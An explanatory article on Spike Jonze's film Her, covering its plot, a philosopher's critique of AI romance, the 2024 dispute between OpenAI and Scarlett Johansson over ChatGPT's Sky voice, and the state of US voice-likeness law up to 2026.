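# "Her" and AI companions: Jonze's film, Altman's tweet and the Sky voice dispute

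## What happens in Her, and what does the story argue?

*Her* is a 2013 American film, written and directed by Spike Jonze, about a lonely man who falls in love with his computer's operating system (OS). The OS, who calls herself Samantha, has no body and is voiced by Scarlett Johansson. The film won the Academy Award for best original screenplay and has since become a standard comparison for AI companions, meaning AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, admires the film. In May 2024 he posted the single word "her" on the day his company demonstrated a new talking model, and Johansson objected that one of ChatGPT's voices, called Sky, sounded like her own. Arguments about the film often focus on particular scenes, so this section describes the plot in some detail.

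### The plot

Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix) lives in a near-future Los Angeles and works for a company that writes personal letters on customers' behalf. He is good at his job. In Jonze's screenplay, *Her* (2011), he has written one couple's letters for eight years, and he mentioned the woman's crooked tooth in the first one after noticing it in a photograph. He manages his own relationships less well. He has lived apart from his wife Catherine for almost a year without signing the divorce papers, he puts off answering his friends, and at night he looks for company in voice chat rooms.

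Then he buys OS ONE, which its maker advertises as "a consciousness". The set-up program asks whether he is social, whether he wants a male or a female voice and how he gets on with his mother, then cuts him off halfway through the last answer. A woman's voice says hello. When Theodore asks her name, she reads a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second and picks Samantha. She sorts his email, proofreads his letters, talks him out of bed and persuades him to go on a blind date, which ends badly. That night he tells Samantha how lonely he is, and she admits she fears that her feelings may be "just programming". He answers that she feels real to him. They make love by talking, and soon he calls her his girlfriend.

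Few people around Theodore mind, but Catherine does. When they meet to sign the papers, he mentions Samantha, and Catherine says it makes her sad that he can't handle real emotions. A moment later she accuses him of having wanted "a wife without the challenges of actually dealing with anything real".

The remark bothers him, and he grows distant. Samantha, who already worries about having no body, finds a volunteer named Isabella through a service that supplies human surrogates to couples like them. Isabella wears an earpiece and a tiny camera and acts as Samantha's body while Samantha speaks. Theodore goes along with it until Samantha asks him to say that he loves her while she looks at his face. He opens his eyes, sees a stranger's lip quiver, and stops. After Isabella leaves, he asks Samantha why she sighs when she doesn't need oxygen, and tells her that she isn't a person. Samantha hangs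 up on him.

Theodore takes the quarrel to his friend Amy, whose own marriage has just ended and who has made friends with an OS that her husband left behind. He asks whether he is in this relationship because he isn't strong enough for a real one. Amy asks whether he thinks it isn't real. She says she can't tell, since she isn't in it, but she is here only briefly and wants to allow herself joy. This doesn't really answer Catherine, who doubts that the relationship is real, because Amy argues only that it may be worth having anyway.

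Theodore apologises, and the couple have their happiest stretch. Samantha compiles his letters into a book and finds a publisher without asking him. She also begins to change. She tells friends she is now glad to have no body, since a body would tie her to one place and eventually die. At a mountain cabin she introduces Theodore to an OS modelled on Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s, and asks whether he minds if she and the OS continue their conversation without words.

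One day Samantha vanishes from Theodore's device because she has shut down for an upgrade that she and other OSes wrote. When she calls back, he asks whether she talks to anyone else while she is talking to him. She says she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641.

Soon afterwards all the OSes leave for a place Samantha says is not of the physical world. Theodore dictates a letter to Catherine, this time in his own name, apologising for everything he needed her to be. He and Amy, whose OS has also left, go up to the roof of their building and watch the sun rise, her head on his shoulder.

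### Where the idea came from

In the early 2000s Jonze followed a link to a website where visitors could exchange messages with an AI program. He told Monks Kaufman in *Spike Jonze* (2014) that the program may have been Alicebot. He asked it why it was so fat, and it answered that this wasn't very nice. He enjoyed himself for about 20 seconds. Then, he recalled in an SBS interview, *Her* (2014), he could tell that the program was only "parroting things it had heard". For the film, he imagined a man in a relationship with something similar that was instead "a fully formed consciousness".

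Jonze said in the Los Angeles Times' *Oscars 2014* (2014) that he probably would have dropped the idea if it had only been about a man and a program. He kept going because he saw a way to write about relationships. He also drew on his divorce from the director Sofia Coppola about a decade earlier, though he was reluctant to discuss his private life with Monks Kaufman. The divorce may be why Catherine is so important in a film that gives her so little screen time.

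Jonze told his cinematographer, Hoyte van Hoytema, that he didn't want a dystopian look, and van Hoytema avoided blue, the stock colour of science fiction, as far as he could. The city is warm, soft and comfortable because Jonze thought loneliness hurts more in a place where you feel you ought to be happy. The setting also matters to the film's argument, because a viewer can't attribute Theodore's attachment to a ruined world that offers him nothing else.

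Samantha Morton originally played the part, speaking into Phoenix's ear from a soundproof booth during the shoot, so much of his performance on screen is a response to her. While editing, Jonze decided that the character needed something different. He replaced Morton with Johansson, recorded her over several months and shot some new scenes. Recasting a part after filming usually means filming it again, but Jonze could change the voice and keep most of the footage, and he judged that this was enough to change the character. The reviewer for Film Comment noticed that, because the audience sees nobody, the voice also reminds them of Johansson in other films.

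### What the story takes as given

*Her* can be read as a thought experiment that takes it as given that Samantha has a mind in order to examine other questions. The plot requires her to have a life of her own. She has thoughts she is embarrassed to tell Theodore, she joins a physics book club, and she eventually leaves him even though he wants her to stay. This is better evidence than the advertisement, since a company selling an OS might call it conscious either way. Other OSes also act independently. Amy knows of a man whose OS keeps rebuffing him, and of a woman who is dating an OS that belongs to somebody else.

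Samantha isn't fully free at first. She tells a four-year-old that she lives inside a computer because she has no choice. By the end, nobody can make her stay. The company that sold her plays no part in the story after the installation and doesn't direct her or try to get her back.

The story leaves open whether Theodore and Samantha's relationship is love, and whether it does him any good. Jonze seems to have liked this ambiguity. When the director Nicole Holofcener told him, in Interview's *Spike Jonze*, that she had come away knowing how he felt about technology, he suggested that this had more to do with her reaction than with him, and said he was excited that people's reactions contradicted each other. In GBH's *spike jonze opens his heart for her* (2013), he objected that intellectual questions about the film were "only half the story".

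### Jollimore's case against the romance

The philosopher Troy Jollimore examines the intellectual half at length in *This Endless Space between the Words* (2015). He grants that a person might fall in love with a program and be happy with it, at least for a while. But he worries that such a relationship could lack what people most want from love without their being able to notice. In a series of arguments, he concedes each point for the sake of discussion before moving to the next.

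Jollimore begins by arguing that people want a lover to take pleasure in their company and to be sad at their misfortunes, and that only a conscious being can do either. David Levy argued in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) that if a robot behaves as if it had emotions, we should regard it as having them. Jollimore replies that if a doll contained a tape player and a timer that made it cry when left alone, nobody would conclude that it suffers. Samantha is far more sophisticated than the doll, so he claims only that we don't know whether she feels anything. He recommends treating such a being well, in case it can suffer, but not taking it as a lover, in case it has no experiences.

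This is a little odd as a reading of the film, because a storyteller, unlike a philosopher, can simply decide that a machine is conscious, and Jonze said that he had a consciousness in mind. It works much better as advice to Theodore, who has only the voice to go on. His best evidence that Samantha wasn't just saying what a customer wants to hear is that she leaves him, which comes too late to help him. Jagoe responds differently to Samantha's fear of being mere programming, arguing in *Depersonalized Intimacy* that ideology and unconscious forces program humans too. That may be true, but it wouldn't tell Theodore whether she feels anything.

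Jollimore also questions whether Samantha is the same person from one day to the next. He thinks that memory can't make her so, because people misremember. If two boys both recall eating cake at a birthday party and only one of them did, what settles the matter is which boy's body ate the cake. Samantha has no body to settle it, so her name may not refer to any continuing person. This is the weakest of his arguments. Samantha's upgrade lets her run without matter, so by the bodily test whoever calls Theodore back afterwards is somebody new, and hardly any viewer will take the scene that way. A record tracing each memory to the event that caused it would also seem to settle which memories are real, without the need for a body.

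He is more persuasive on why a body matters to a lover. Couples who live apart make do with the telephone, but they know it is a substitute for being in the same room, which Theodore and Samantha can never be. (The screenplay has them kiss when they part, but as Jollimore notes, the film does not.) He adds, following the psychologist William James, that emotions may consist largely of bodily sensations such as a racing heart, in which case Samantha might not feel love or anger.

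The surrogate scene partly supports Jollimore. But Theodore can't bear the presence of somebody else's body in that scene, and after he apologises, he and Samantha are happier than they were before, although she still has no body. Bergen takes nearly the opposite view to Jollimore's in *Moving "Past Matter"* (2014), arguing that the central relationship calls into question "our nostalgic privileging of corporeality".

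The remaining issue is Samantha's love for 641 other people. Jollimore draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who described romantic love as the desire to form a "we" with one particular person, so that whatever happens to your partner also happens to you. Theodore's good and bad days can't affect Samantha very much if hundreds of other lovers are having theirs at the same time. She protests that the heart expands with loving and that he loses nothing. Jollimore answers that people care about their share of a lover's attention at least as much as the amount. Someone who wants a faithful partner would not be consoled to hear that the partner has enough sexual energy for everyone. Theodore expresses the same feeling when he tells Samantha, "You're mine or you're not mine."

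Jollimore's argument fits the plot closely here, except in its timing. He describes a parallel, secret life and a separation that existed all along, but in the screenplay Samantha says that her other loves began over the last few weeks. If she is telling the truth, Theodore did have something like Nozick's "we" for a time, and lost it as she grew. Jollimore could reply that a mind of her capacity was never going to centre on one man. But by Samantha's account, the ending is a more ordinary heartbreak than Jollimore describes, and one Theodore has been through before. When he told her what went wrong in his marriage, he said the hard part was "growing without growing apart".

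Jollimore concludes that the film criticizes the dream of enjoying something like love without having to deal with other people, and he suspects that some viewers missed this. Catherine makes the same charge, but Theodore has a great deal to deal with in Samantha. She quarrels, sulks over old remarks, wants things that he doesn't want, and leaves. He may have hoped at first for a wife without challenges, but he didn't get one. Jollimore partly concedes this, calling Samantha independent and uncontrollable. He then turns to the more constrained companion that Levy expects people to prefer because it is dependable. He and Catherine have a strong case against that kind of companion.

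### Does she do him good?

During his relationship with Samantha, Theodore signs his divorce papers, takes pride in his writing again and goes on a double date with a colleague. He also panics when he can't reach her, and talks about her as if he owns her. Critics interpret the story differently. Gross, in *Becoming Human* (2014), reads it as Theodore's "developmental journey". *Spike Jonze's Her and the Essence of Intimacy*, in Bright Lights Film Journal, argues that he cannot live to his full potential while they stay together, only partly because she has no body.

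The last scenes can support both readings. After the quarrel over the surrogate, Theodore tells Samantha that he used to hide his anger from Catherine and then deny it, and that he doesn't want to do that any more. His letter to Catherine looks like the result, so Samantha seems to have taught him something, or at least given him somewhere to practise. But he writes it only after she has gone, and the hand he holds on the roof is Amy's. MUBI Notebook's *Person to Person* finds that the ending affirms the value of flesh-and-blood connection without undercutting the romance, which seems right. The film gives no way to tell whether Theodore would have written the letter if Samantha had stayed.

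## What happened between OpenAI and Scarlett Johansson?

Jonze recast Samantha because he thought she needed a different voice. In early 2023 OpenAI also had to choose a voice, for ChatGPT, which until then had answered only in text. Most of the known dates are OpenAI's own, from *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a blog post it published during the dispute. The Wall Street Journal's *Behind the Scenes of Scarlett Johansson's Battle With OpenAI* (2024) adds details from internal documents and people familiar with the talks.

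### Casting Sky

On 10 May 2023 casting directors working for OpenAI put out a flyer seeking non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45. Over 400 applied in less than a week. Documents the Journal reviewed describe a warm, charismatic voice that a listener would trust at once, with "nothing 'put on'". The casting team cut the field to 14 and presented its favourites to OpenAI, which chose five and named the voices Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors flew to San Francisco in June and July to record. OpenAI says Sky's actress was in the studio in July.

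According to the Journal, Altman then contacted Johansson's agent, Bryan Lourd, in mid-August, during a Hollywood actors' strike that was partly about AI. He spoke to Johansson herself on 11 September, and she turned him down a week later. In an interview the following summer, quoted in Movieguide's *Scarlett Johansson Isn't Bitter Over Disney Legal Battle*, she said that the job went against her "core values", that it would have been strange for her children, and that only her husband knew of the offer.

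OpenAI released the five voices on 25 September 2023. Users immediately noticed that Sky sounded like Johansson, according to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*. But the feature attracted little attention that autumn, and the public did not know that Johansson had just refused to take part in it.

### The demonstration and the letters

On 10 May 2024 Altman texted Lourd to ask whether Johansson might reconsider, and said he wanted to show her something he had been working on. The two sides couldn't find a time to meet. On Monday 13 May OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice with little delay and in an expressive tone, and demonstrated it with the Sky voice. Many viewers found Sky's banter with OpenAI's staff flirtatious. Altman posted "her" the same day, and Johansson's friends began writing to ask whether she had worked on the project.

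Lourd called Altman, told him that the tool sounded as if OpenAI had trained it on Johansson's voice, and asked OpenAI to apologize and remove the voice. People familiar with the call told the Journal that Altman was incredulous that anyone would think it sounded like her. On 15 May, Johansson's lawyers sent a letter asking OpenAI to stop using the voice and explain where it came from. OpenAI's lawyers offered the names of the casting directors but not of the actress. Johansson's lawyers sent a second letter on Sunday 19 May, and just before midnight in California, OpenAI announced that it was pausing Sky.

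Both sides issued statements the next day. Johansson wrote that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief", according to NPR's report *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), published by Michigan Public. She said her closest friends and news outlets could not tell Sky's voice from hers, and that Altman's tweet had insinuated the similarity was intentional. She called for transparency and for legislation to protect people's likenesses. Altman replied that the voice was not hers, that OpenAI had never intended it to resemble hers, and that it had cast Sky's actress "before any outreach to Ms. Johansson". He added that OpenAI had paused Sky out of respect for Johansson, and apologised for not communicating better.

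OpenAI's blog post of 19 May originally left out Altman's approaches to Johansson. The company added them on 22 May, two days after she made them public. The omission can't have helped OpenAI's credibility, though it doesn't show that the company copied anyone.

### Two common errors

Sky had been in ChatGPT for more than seven months when GPT-4o appeared, and its actress had recorded it before Altman contacted Johansson's agent. Many retellings wrongly say that OpenAI created Sky after Johansson said no. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, dates Sky's release to the day after Altman's tweet. As recently as August 2026, TechRadar's *'When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered and in* described Altman as going ahead with a near-indistinguishable voice after she declined. Johansson's own statement probably encouraged the mistake by calling Sky the "newest system".

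But the early casting is better evidence of whose voice Sky was than of how OpenAI had it perform in 2024. GPT-4o gave Sky a much livelier delivery, and OpenAI says the voice actors did additional work for the new model. The public couldn't yet use that version, which OpenAI planned to offer to paying customers in the following weeks. So OpenAI withdrew the older Sky from ChatGPT, although it was the version in the demonstration that had upset Johansson. One user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *OpenAI reveals details about ChatGPT voices along with special reference to Sky*, didn't think Sky sounded like Johansson at all and attributed the perceived likeness to GPT-4o's expressiveness.

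The other error is the claim that Johansson sued, which appears in The Conversation's *ChatGPT and the movie Her are just the latest example of the*. Her lawyers' letters asked OpenAI how it had made the voice and, according to the Journal, asked it to stop using the voice, but no lawsuit seems to have followed. Sidebottom (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson's Fight Against OpenAI*, thought a court was unlikely to have to decide the matter soon because OpenAI had already withdrawn the voice. Von Keitz (2025), in *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?*, still described the issues as in dispute.

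Johansson kept up her criticism in public. In July 2024, the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd asked her whether Altman would make a good Marvel villain. According to *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back, says OpenAI's billionaire CEO Sam Altman* (Berger, 2024), she answered, "I guess he would — maybe with a robotic arm." She also told Dowd that she had actively avoided the debate about AI and was angry to find herself in it. She later told Vanity Fair that AI needed agreed boundaries and that she wished more public figures would say so, Fox News reported.

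### What the two sides disagree about

Nobody disputes that Altman asked Johansson to lend ChatGPT her voice, that she refused, and that he asked again just before the launch. They mainly disagree about what the job was. In *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel to deal*, Gerut (2024) reported that Johansson said Altman wanted to hire her to voice the ChatGPT system. OpenAI says he offered her a place as a sixth voice, alongside Sky and four others.

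If Altman wanted Johansson to be *the* voice of ChatGPT, Sky looks like a substitute for an actress who had said no, but less so if he wanted her as a sixth voice, because users could then have chosen between her and Sky. The dates support OpenAI's account, since it had already recorded five voices and was two weeks from releasing them. But both accounts may be honest. Altman told Johansson that her voice would be comforting to people who were uneasy about AI, and people close to him told the Journal that he wanted her as an additional voice or to promote the product. A film star hired for that purpose might well have seen herself as the voice of ChatGPT, even if users could choose others.

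They also differ on smaller points. OpenAI says Johansson declined through her agent, while the Journal's sources say she told Altman directly. She says he approached her again two days before the demonstration, while OpenAI says it was three. OpenAI says it paused Sky out of respect, but Johansson says it agreed "reluctantly" after she hired lawyers. The timing supports her, because OpenAI kept Sky available for four days after the first letter and withdrew it on the day of the second.

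### Did OpenAI copy her voice?

People who accused OpenAI of copying Johansson could have meant that it built Sky from recordings of her or that it hired someone to imitate her. Either would be serious. In the 1980s, the singer Bette Midler won a case against Ford over a human impersonator.

The best evidence on both points comes from a Washington Post investigation published on 22 May, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The Post examined casting documents, interviewed people involved in the process, and found no request for a voice like Johansson's. Speaking anonymously, the agent of Sky's actress said her client had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The Post also heard brief recordings from the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

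The voice test is more persuasive than the documents because, if the actress already sounded like Sky when she auditioned, OpenAI did not need Johansson's recordings to produce the voice, and no OpenAI director had yet had a chance to coach her. In a statement through her agent, the actress wrote that the backlash sometimes felt personal, "being that it's just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

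This evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the documents, and a company would be unlikely to hand over incriminating ones. According to the Journal, OpenAI also asked the actors to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the actress wasn't a disinterested witness. Casting records also couldn't show a preference that nobody wrote down. A pool of over 400 applicants probably contained a few women who sounded somewhat like Johansson, and somebody who wanted such a voice could have picked one of them without saying why.

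Joanne Jang, who led work on ChatGPT's behaviour, told the Post that she kept the project to a small group and that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the final decisions. Jang said Altman was travelling for much of the casting and wasn't closely involved. Murati told NPR that she'd had to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people compared it to Sky's. The Journal's sources said that few people at OpenAI knew Altman had approached Johansson, including some who worked on the voices. If these accounts are right, Altman's approach to Johansson was separate from the casting of Sky.

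NPR also asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure the resemblance, and published the results in Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*. The researchers used several AI models to compare Sky's voice, taken from OpenAI's demonstrations, with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the actresses' voices were, though the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as even more similar.

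The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about a dozen of the 600 actresses were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. If OpenAI had built Sky from her recordings, she should have consistently ranked first. The laboratory also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher and its delivery more expressive than Johansson's in *Her*, while Johansson was slightly breathier. But the researchers estimated that the two voices would come from vocal tracts of identical length. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

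The result gives Johansson's side some support. If Sky had no connection with her, she would have only about a one in fifty chance of landing among the closest 2%. But NPR commissioned the test because listeners had already noticed the likeness, so the result mainly confirms that they weren't imagining it. OpenAI had also asked for a warm, charismatic voice that inspires trust. Samantha fits that description, which makes a chance resemblance more likely.

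A second expert, Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, reached a firmer conclusion. He shared an analysis with IT Brew that found no evidence of a match between Johansson's voice and Sky. He thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned her voice, though he cautioned that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it trained Sky on. His result is compatible with the university's, because two different people can sound alike. For the same reason, his analysis wouldn't detect an impersonator. There is little evidence about whether Sky was an impersonation beyond the audition recordings and the word of the people involved.

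### What did Altman mean by "her"?

Johansson took the tweet as a hint that Sky was meant to sound like her. Altman may instead have meant that people could now talk to a computer as Theodore talks to Samantha, regardless of whose voice it used. Laptop Mag's *Sam Altman's GPT-4o joke is perfect for all the wrong reasons* interpreted the tweet in roughly this way, as a comparison of ChatGPT's new abilities with Samantha's.

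Altman's blog post that day, *GPT-4o*, fits the second reading. In it, he called the new voice and video mode the best computer interface he had ever used and said it felt like "AI from the movies". He had praised *Her* the previous September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. In the edited conversation that Salesforce published as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he named it as his favourite film about AI and called its idea of a conversational interface "incredibly prophetic". In BGR's fuller version, he added that the film had "certainly more than a little bit inspired us". Murati, by contrast, told NPR in the week of the launch that OpenAI's technology wasn't based on the film.

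Altman praised the interface in these remarks on 12 September 2023, the opening day of the conference, and didn't mention Johansson's performance. This suggests that the interface was what interested him, but he had asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT the day before, and he asked her again three days before the tweet. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain why Altman was still contacting her so close to the launch if it never intended Sky to sound like her.

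Altman may have wanted Johansson for reasons unrelated to Sky, such as her fame and her connection with the film. It would also have been risky to hint that Sky could pass for Johansson while he still hoped that she would say yes, because she was the person most likely to object. His reported surprise when Lourd called suggests that he hadn't thought about the likeness, though he could have been pretending. But he had twice tried to recruit Johansson, so it's hard to believe that he had only interface design in mind when he posted the title of her film. He probably meant the film as a whole, including its voice, and didn't think about the voice separately.

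Altman's tweet is weak evidence about how OpenAI made Sky, because he posted it a year after the casting call. At worst, it shows that by May 2024 he had noticed the resemblance and was happy to exploit it.

### What is still unknown

Sky resembled Johansson, though about a dozen actresses in the university's sample resembled Sky at least as closely. OpenAI almost certainly didn't build the voice from her recordings, and nobody has produced evidence that it asked an actress to imitate her. Altman clearly wanted people to think of *Her* when they heard GPT-4o, but the evidence doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI wanted them to think of Johansson when they heard Sky.

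NPR noted that Altman might have privately told the casting team to use Johansson as inspiration. OpenAI says he was not closely involved in the casting, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Less is known about OpenAI's choices in 2024. After Johansson had refused to take part, the company presented GPT-4o with the one of its five voices that users had been comparing to hers since the previous September. The casting records date from 2023, so they can't explain that decision. It is also unclear how much anyone shaped Sky's playful manner in the demonstration. Murati said that the model was reacting to the people who spoke to it and that its tone was "not preset". A lawsuit might have forced OpenAI to disclose more about these decisions.

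## What was the dispute taken to show?

Johansson never sued, so no court ruled on who was right, and commentators drew their own conclusions. Many did so within two days of her statement, before the Washington Post reported how OpenAI had cast Sky. The most popular conclusion was that AI companies take what people refuse to give them. The casting records weaken that conclusion and would have made a lawsuit harder to win. They have little relevance to two other complaints, that Altman misread *Her* and that Sky revived an old male fantasy.

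### Consent

The day after Johansson's statement, Warzel (2024) argued in the Atlantic article *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* that the affair was the whole AI industry in miniature. By this account, companies had built generative AI on other people's work, generally without asking, and excused this because they expected to remake the world economy, which made copyright seem minor. Warzel cited a video in which an OpenAI engineer, Jeff Wu, called it "kind of deeply unfair" that a few people could build AI and take everyone's jobs, then added that in some sense nobody could stop them. A technology executive also told Warzel that the industry's licensing deals resembled a hostage situation, because publishers suspected that AI companies would take their articles anyway and settled for a small fee. On this view, OpenAI treated Johansson the same way, asking politely for her consent but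 not needing it.

Sky is a poor example of Warzel's complaint about the industry, though he may be right about the industry itself. OpenAI advertised for actors and hired one who used her own voice. Joanne Jang of OpenAI said in the Post's report, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted, that she had played the actors an AI version of their voices so that they knew how realistic it could sound. She also "gave them an out" if they were uncomfortable. Sky's actress said that she understood what she was agreeing to, though she found it "honestly kind of scary territory". She then lost the role because she sounded like a more famous actress who had turned OpenAI down. If consent is what matters, hers should count too. Warzel wrote a day before the Post's report, and said that Johansson's accusations would validate suspicions of the industry "if true". His complaint about training data doesn't depend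 on her accusations.

Other critics thought the actress's consent didn't settle the matter. CASMI's *OpenAI's Misstep with Scarlett Johansson's Voice*, from a research centre at Northwestern University, accepted that OpenAI might well have used another actress, but objected that a company can't profess to love someone's voice and then use a similar one without her permission. The Washington Post's *What Scarlett Johansson vs. ChatGPT says about AI*, an opinion piece that the newspaper updated with its own reporting, called the idea of a coincidence "more fantastical than the robot apocalypse".

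CASMI's rule is too strict to apply generally. Under it, OpenAI would have given Johansson a veto over a woman it had already recorded, simply by approaching Johansson in the late summer of 2023. But CASMI's objection has more force against what OpenAI did in 2024. Johansson had refused to lend ChatGPT both her voice and her association with *Her*, and Altman had told her how much her voice would reassure people. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with Sky and Altman posted the title of her film, the company got some of that association for nothing. This is a much smaller offence than stealing a voice, but the casting records can't excuse it, because they concern choices OpenAI made a year earlier.

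Adam Bhala Lough, a documentary director, believed the larger charge. He had promised studios an interview with Altman, who didn't answer his calls, texts or emails. Lough had already thought of making a deepfake of Altman instead. He told Nolan (2026), in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI*, that the Johansson affair "really just gave me license to do it". He explained, "Like he did this to her, so I'm going to do it to him." He flew to India, hired an actor to play Altman and had ChatGPT write a script. *Deepfaking Sam Altman* opened in New York in January 2026.

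This was disproportionate as retaliation, because Lough set out to copy a particular man without his consent, and the casting records suggest that OpenAI did not do that to Johansson. Lough's producers, worried about the legal risk, pressed him into giving up the deepfake. By then, to his surprise, he had become attached to it.

### Midler v. Ford

Lawyers who thought Johansson could win usually cited Bette Midler's case, *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*. It concerns the right of publicity, which in many US states lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or, in some states, voice. The facts of the case come from Judge John Noonan's 1988 appeal ruling.

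In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, was making a series of car commercials with songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes for the ten songs where it failed. The agency had won Ford's approval for using "Do You Want To Dance" by playing Midler's recording. It then called her manager, who declined on learning that the job was a commercial. The agency turned to Ula Hedwig, who had sung backing vocals for Midler for ten years, played her the record and told her to "sound as much as possible like" it. Her imitation was so close that friends of hers thought they were hearing Midler.

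The trial judge compared the defendants' behaviour to that of "the average thief" but could find no law against it. Noonan, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed that most of the obvious laws were no use to Midler:

- The agency had a licence for the song, and nobody can copyright a voice.
- California's publicity statute covered the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.
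- Midler didn't make commercials, so Ford wasn't competing with her.

Noonan relied on an older case about a racing driver, Lothar Motschenbacher. A cigarette commercial had shown Motschenbacher's car with the number changed and his features hidden, yet some viewers recognised the car and inferred that he was endorsing the product. The court held that California protects the attributes of a person's identity, even when an advertisement neither names him nor shows his face. Noonan reasoned that a voice is more personal than a car. He also argued that Midler's voice must have been worth something to the defendants, because they had tried to hire her and had told somebody to imitate her.

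He limited the ruling to cases where a professional singer's distinctive voice is widely known and "is deliberately imitated in order to sell a product", and he expressly declined to say that every imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. The ruling entitled Midler only to a trial. She went on to win damages from the agency, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Supreme Court had let the result stand. The singer Tom Waits won about $2.5 million in a similar case over an imitation of his raspy voice in a Doritos commercial.

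### Would it have covered Sky?

Young & Rubicam hired an imitator after Midler turned it down. OpenAI hired Sky's actress before it asked Johansson, so it can't have cast the actress because Johansson refused. No one has produced an instruction to imitate Johansson, either. On the known facts, Noonan's ruling, as worded, doesn't cover Sky. In TechnoLlama's *The Scarlett Letter*, a legal blogger who studies voice cloning wrote that he had at first thought the affair so similar to Midler's and Waits's cases that it was "case closed". The dates then made him doubt this, he heard no resemblance when he compared the two voices, and the Post's report persuaded him that OpenAI had probably chosen the voice without Johansson in mind.

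A court could still have gone further than Noonan did. In CNN's *Why OpenAI should fear a Scarlett Johansson lawsuit*, John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thought that OpenAI's dealings with Johansson and Altman's tweet made the company likely to lose even if its actress "just happens to sound like Johansson". The article did not take account of the casting records, but they don't undermine his view, because he had already assumed a natural resemblance. In the same article, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI might have had a plausible defence if it hadn't spent two weeks hinting that it had created Samantha.

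The racing driver's case shows how such an argument might work. The cigarette company used things that people associated with Motschenbacher to point to him, without imitating him. Altman posted the title of a film in which Johansson plays a talking AI on the day OpenAI introduced a talking AI, and that could point to her in the same way. His two approaches to her would have helped her show that the association was worth something to OpenAI.

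Joe Patrice of Above the Law (2024) was more sceptical. Midler and Waits were singers whose imitators seemed to endorse a product, whereas people said Sky sounded like Samantha, a character Jonze wrote and directed. Patrice imagined the studio making a sequel to *Her* and telling a new actress to imitate Johansson. Nobody would expect Johansson to be able to sue over that. Sidebottom also doubted that she had the right at all, noting that only 14 of her 79 screen credits were for voice acting. The count matters less than whether people recognise her voice, and she performed her part in *Her* with her voice alone. Patrice's example is harder to answer, although a studio that owns a character has a better claim to reuse it than a software company does.

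FIRE's *Can someone own a voice?* suggests another defence, that customers valued Sky for what it could do and would have valued it whoever it sounded like. This is plausible for most uses of ChatGPT, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's efforts to recruit a film star.

Johansson probably had an arguable but not strong case. She would first have had to convince a jury that listeners could identify her in Sky's voice. OpenAI's best evidence that it didn't intend the resemblance would have been its casting records.

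### Voice law since 2024

Johansson got Sky withdrawn within a week by having lawyers write two letters, so the law does not seem to have left her helpless. But she is very famous, and OpenAI is in California. Some states protect only celebrities' voices, and others have no such law. Britain has no right of publicity in a voice, as TechnoLlama points out.

The closest parallel to Sky since then is radio host David Greene's January 2026 lawsuit, which alleges that Google copied his voice for NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle News' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene's complaint cites a forensic analysis that found, with only 53–60% confidence, that Google had trained the voice on his recordings.

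Google moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law overrides Greene's claims, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). In July the judge sent it back to state court. According to a summary by Hussain (2026), the judge found the voice claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". The comparison is encouraging for people in Greene's position, but the judge was deciding which court should hear the case, not whether Google had done anything wrong.

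Congress has not passed the law that Johansson asked for. The leading proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which senators first circulated as a draft in 2023 and reintroduced in May 2026. According to S&P Global, it would create a federal right over one's voice and visual likeness, and hold liable anyone who distributes an unauthorised AI replica and platforms that knowingly host one. The bill would override future state laws on digital replicas but leave existing ones in place. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this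 Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

It isn't clear that the act would have helped Johansson. Sky was a digital replica, but apparently of an actress who had agreed to it, and a court would have had to decide whether it was also a replica of Johansson. This may be why the bill doesn't trouble OpenAI. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists the company among the supporters of the earlier Senate version. The law professor Jennifer Rothman warned that the same 2023 draft, by creating rights in dead performers' voices, could let record labels generate cheap new performances by them, which would hurt living singers.

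### Did Altman misunderstand the film?

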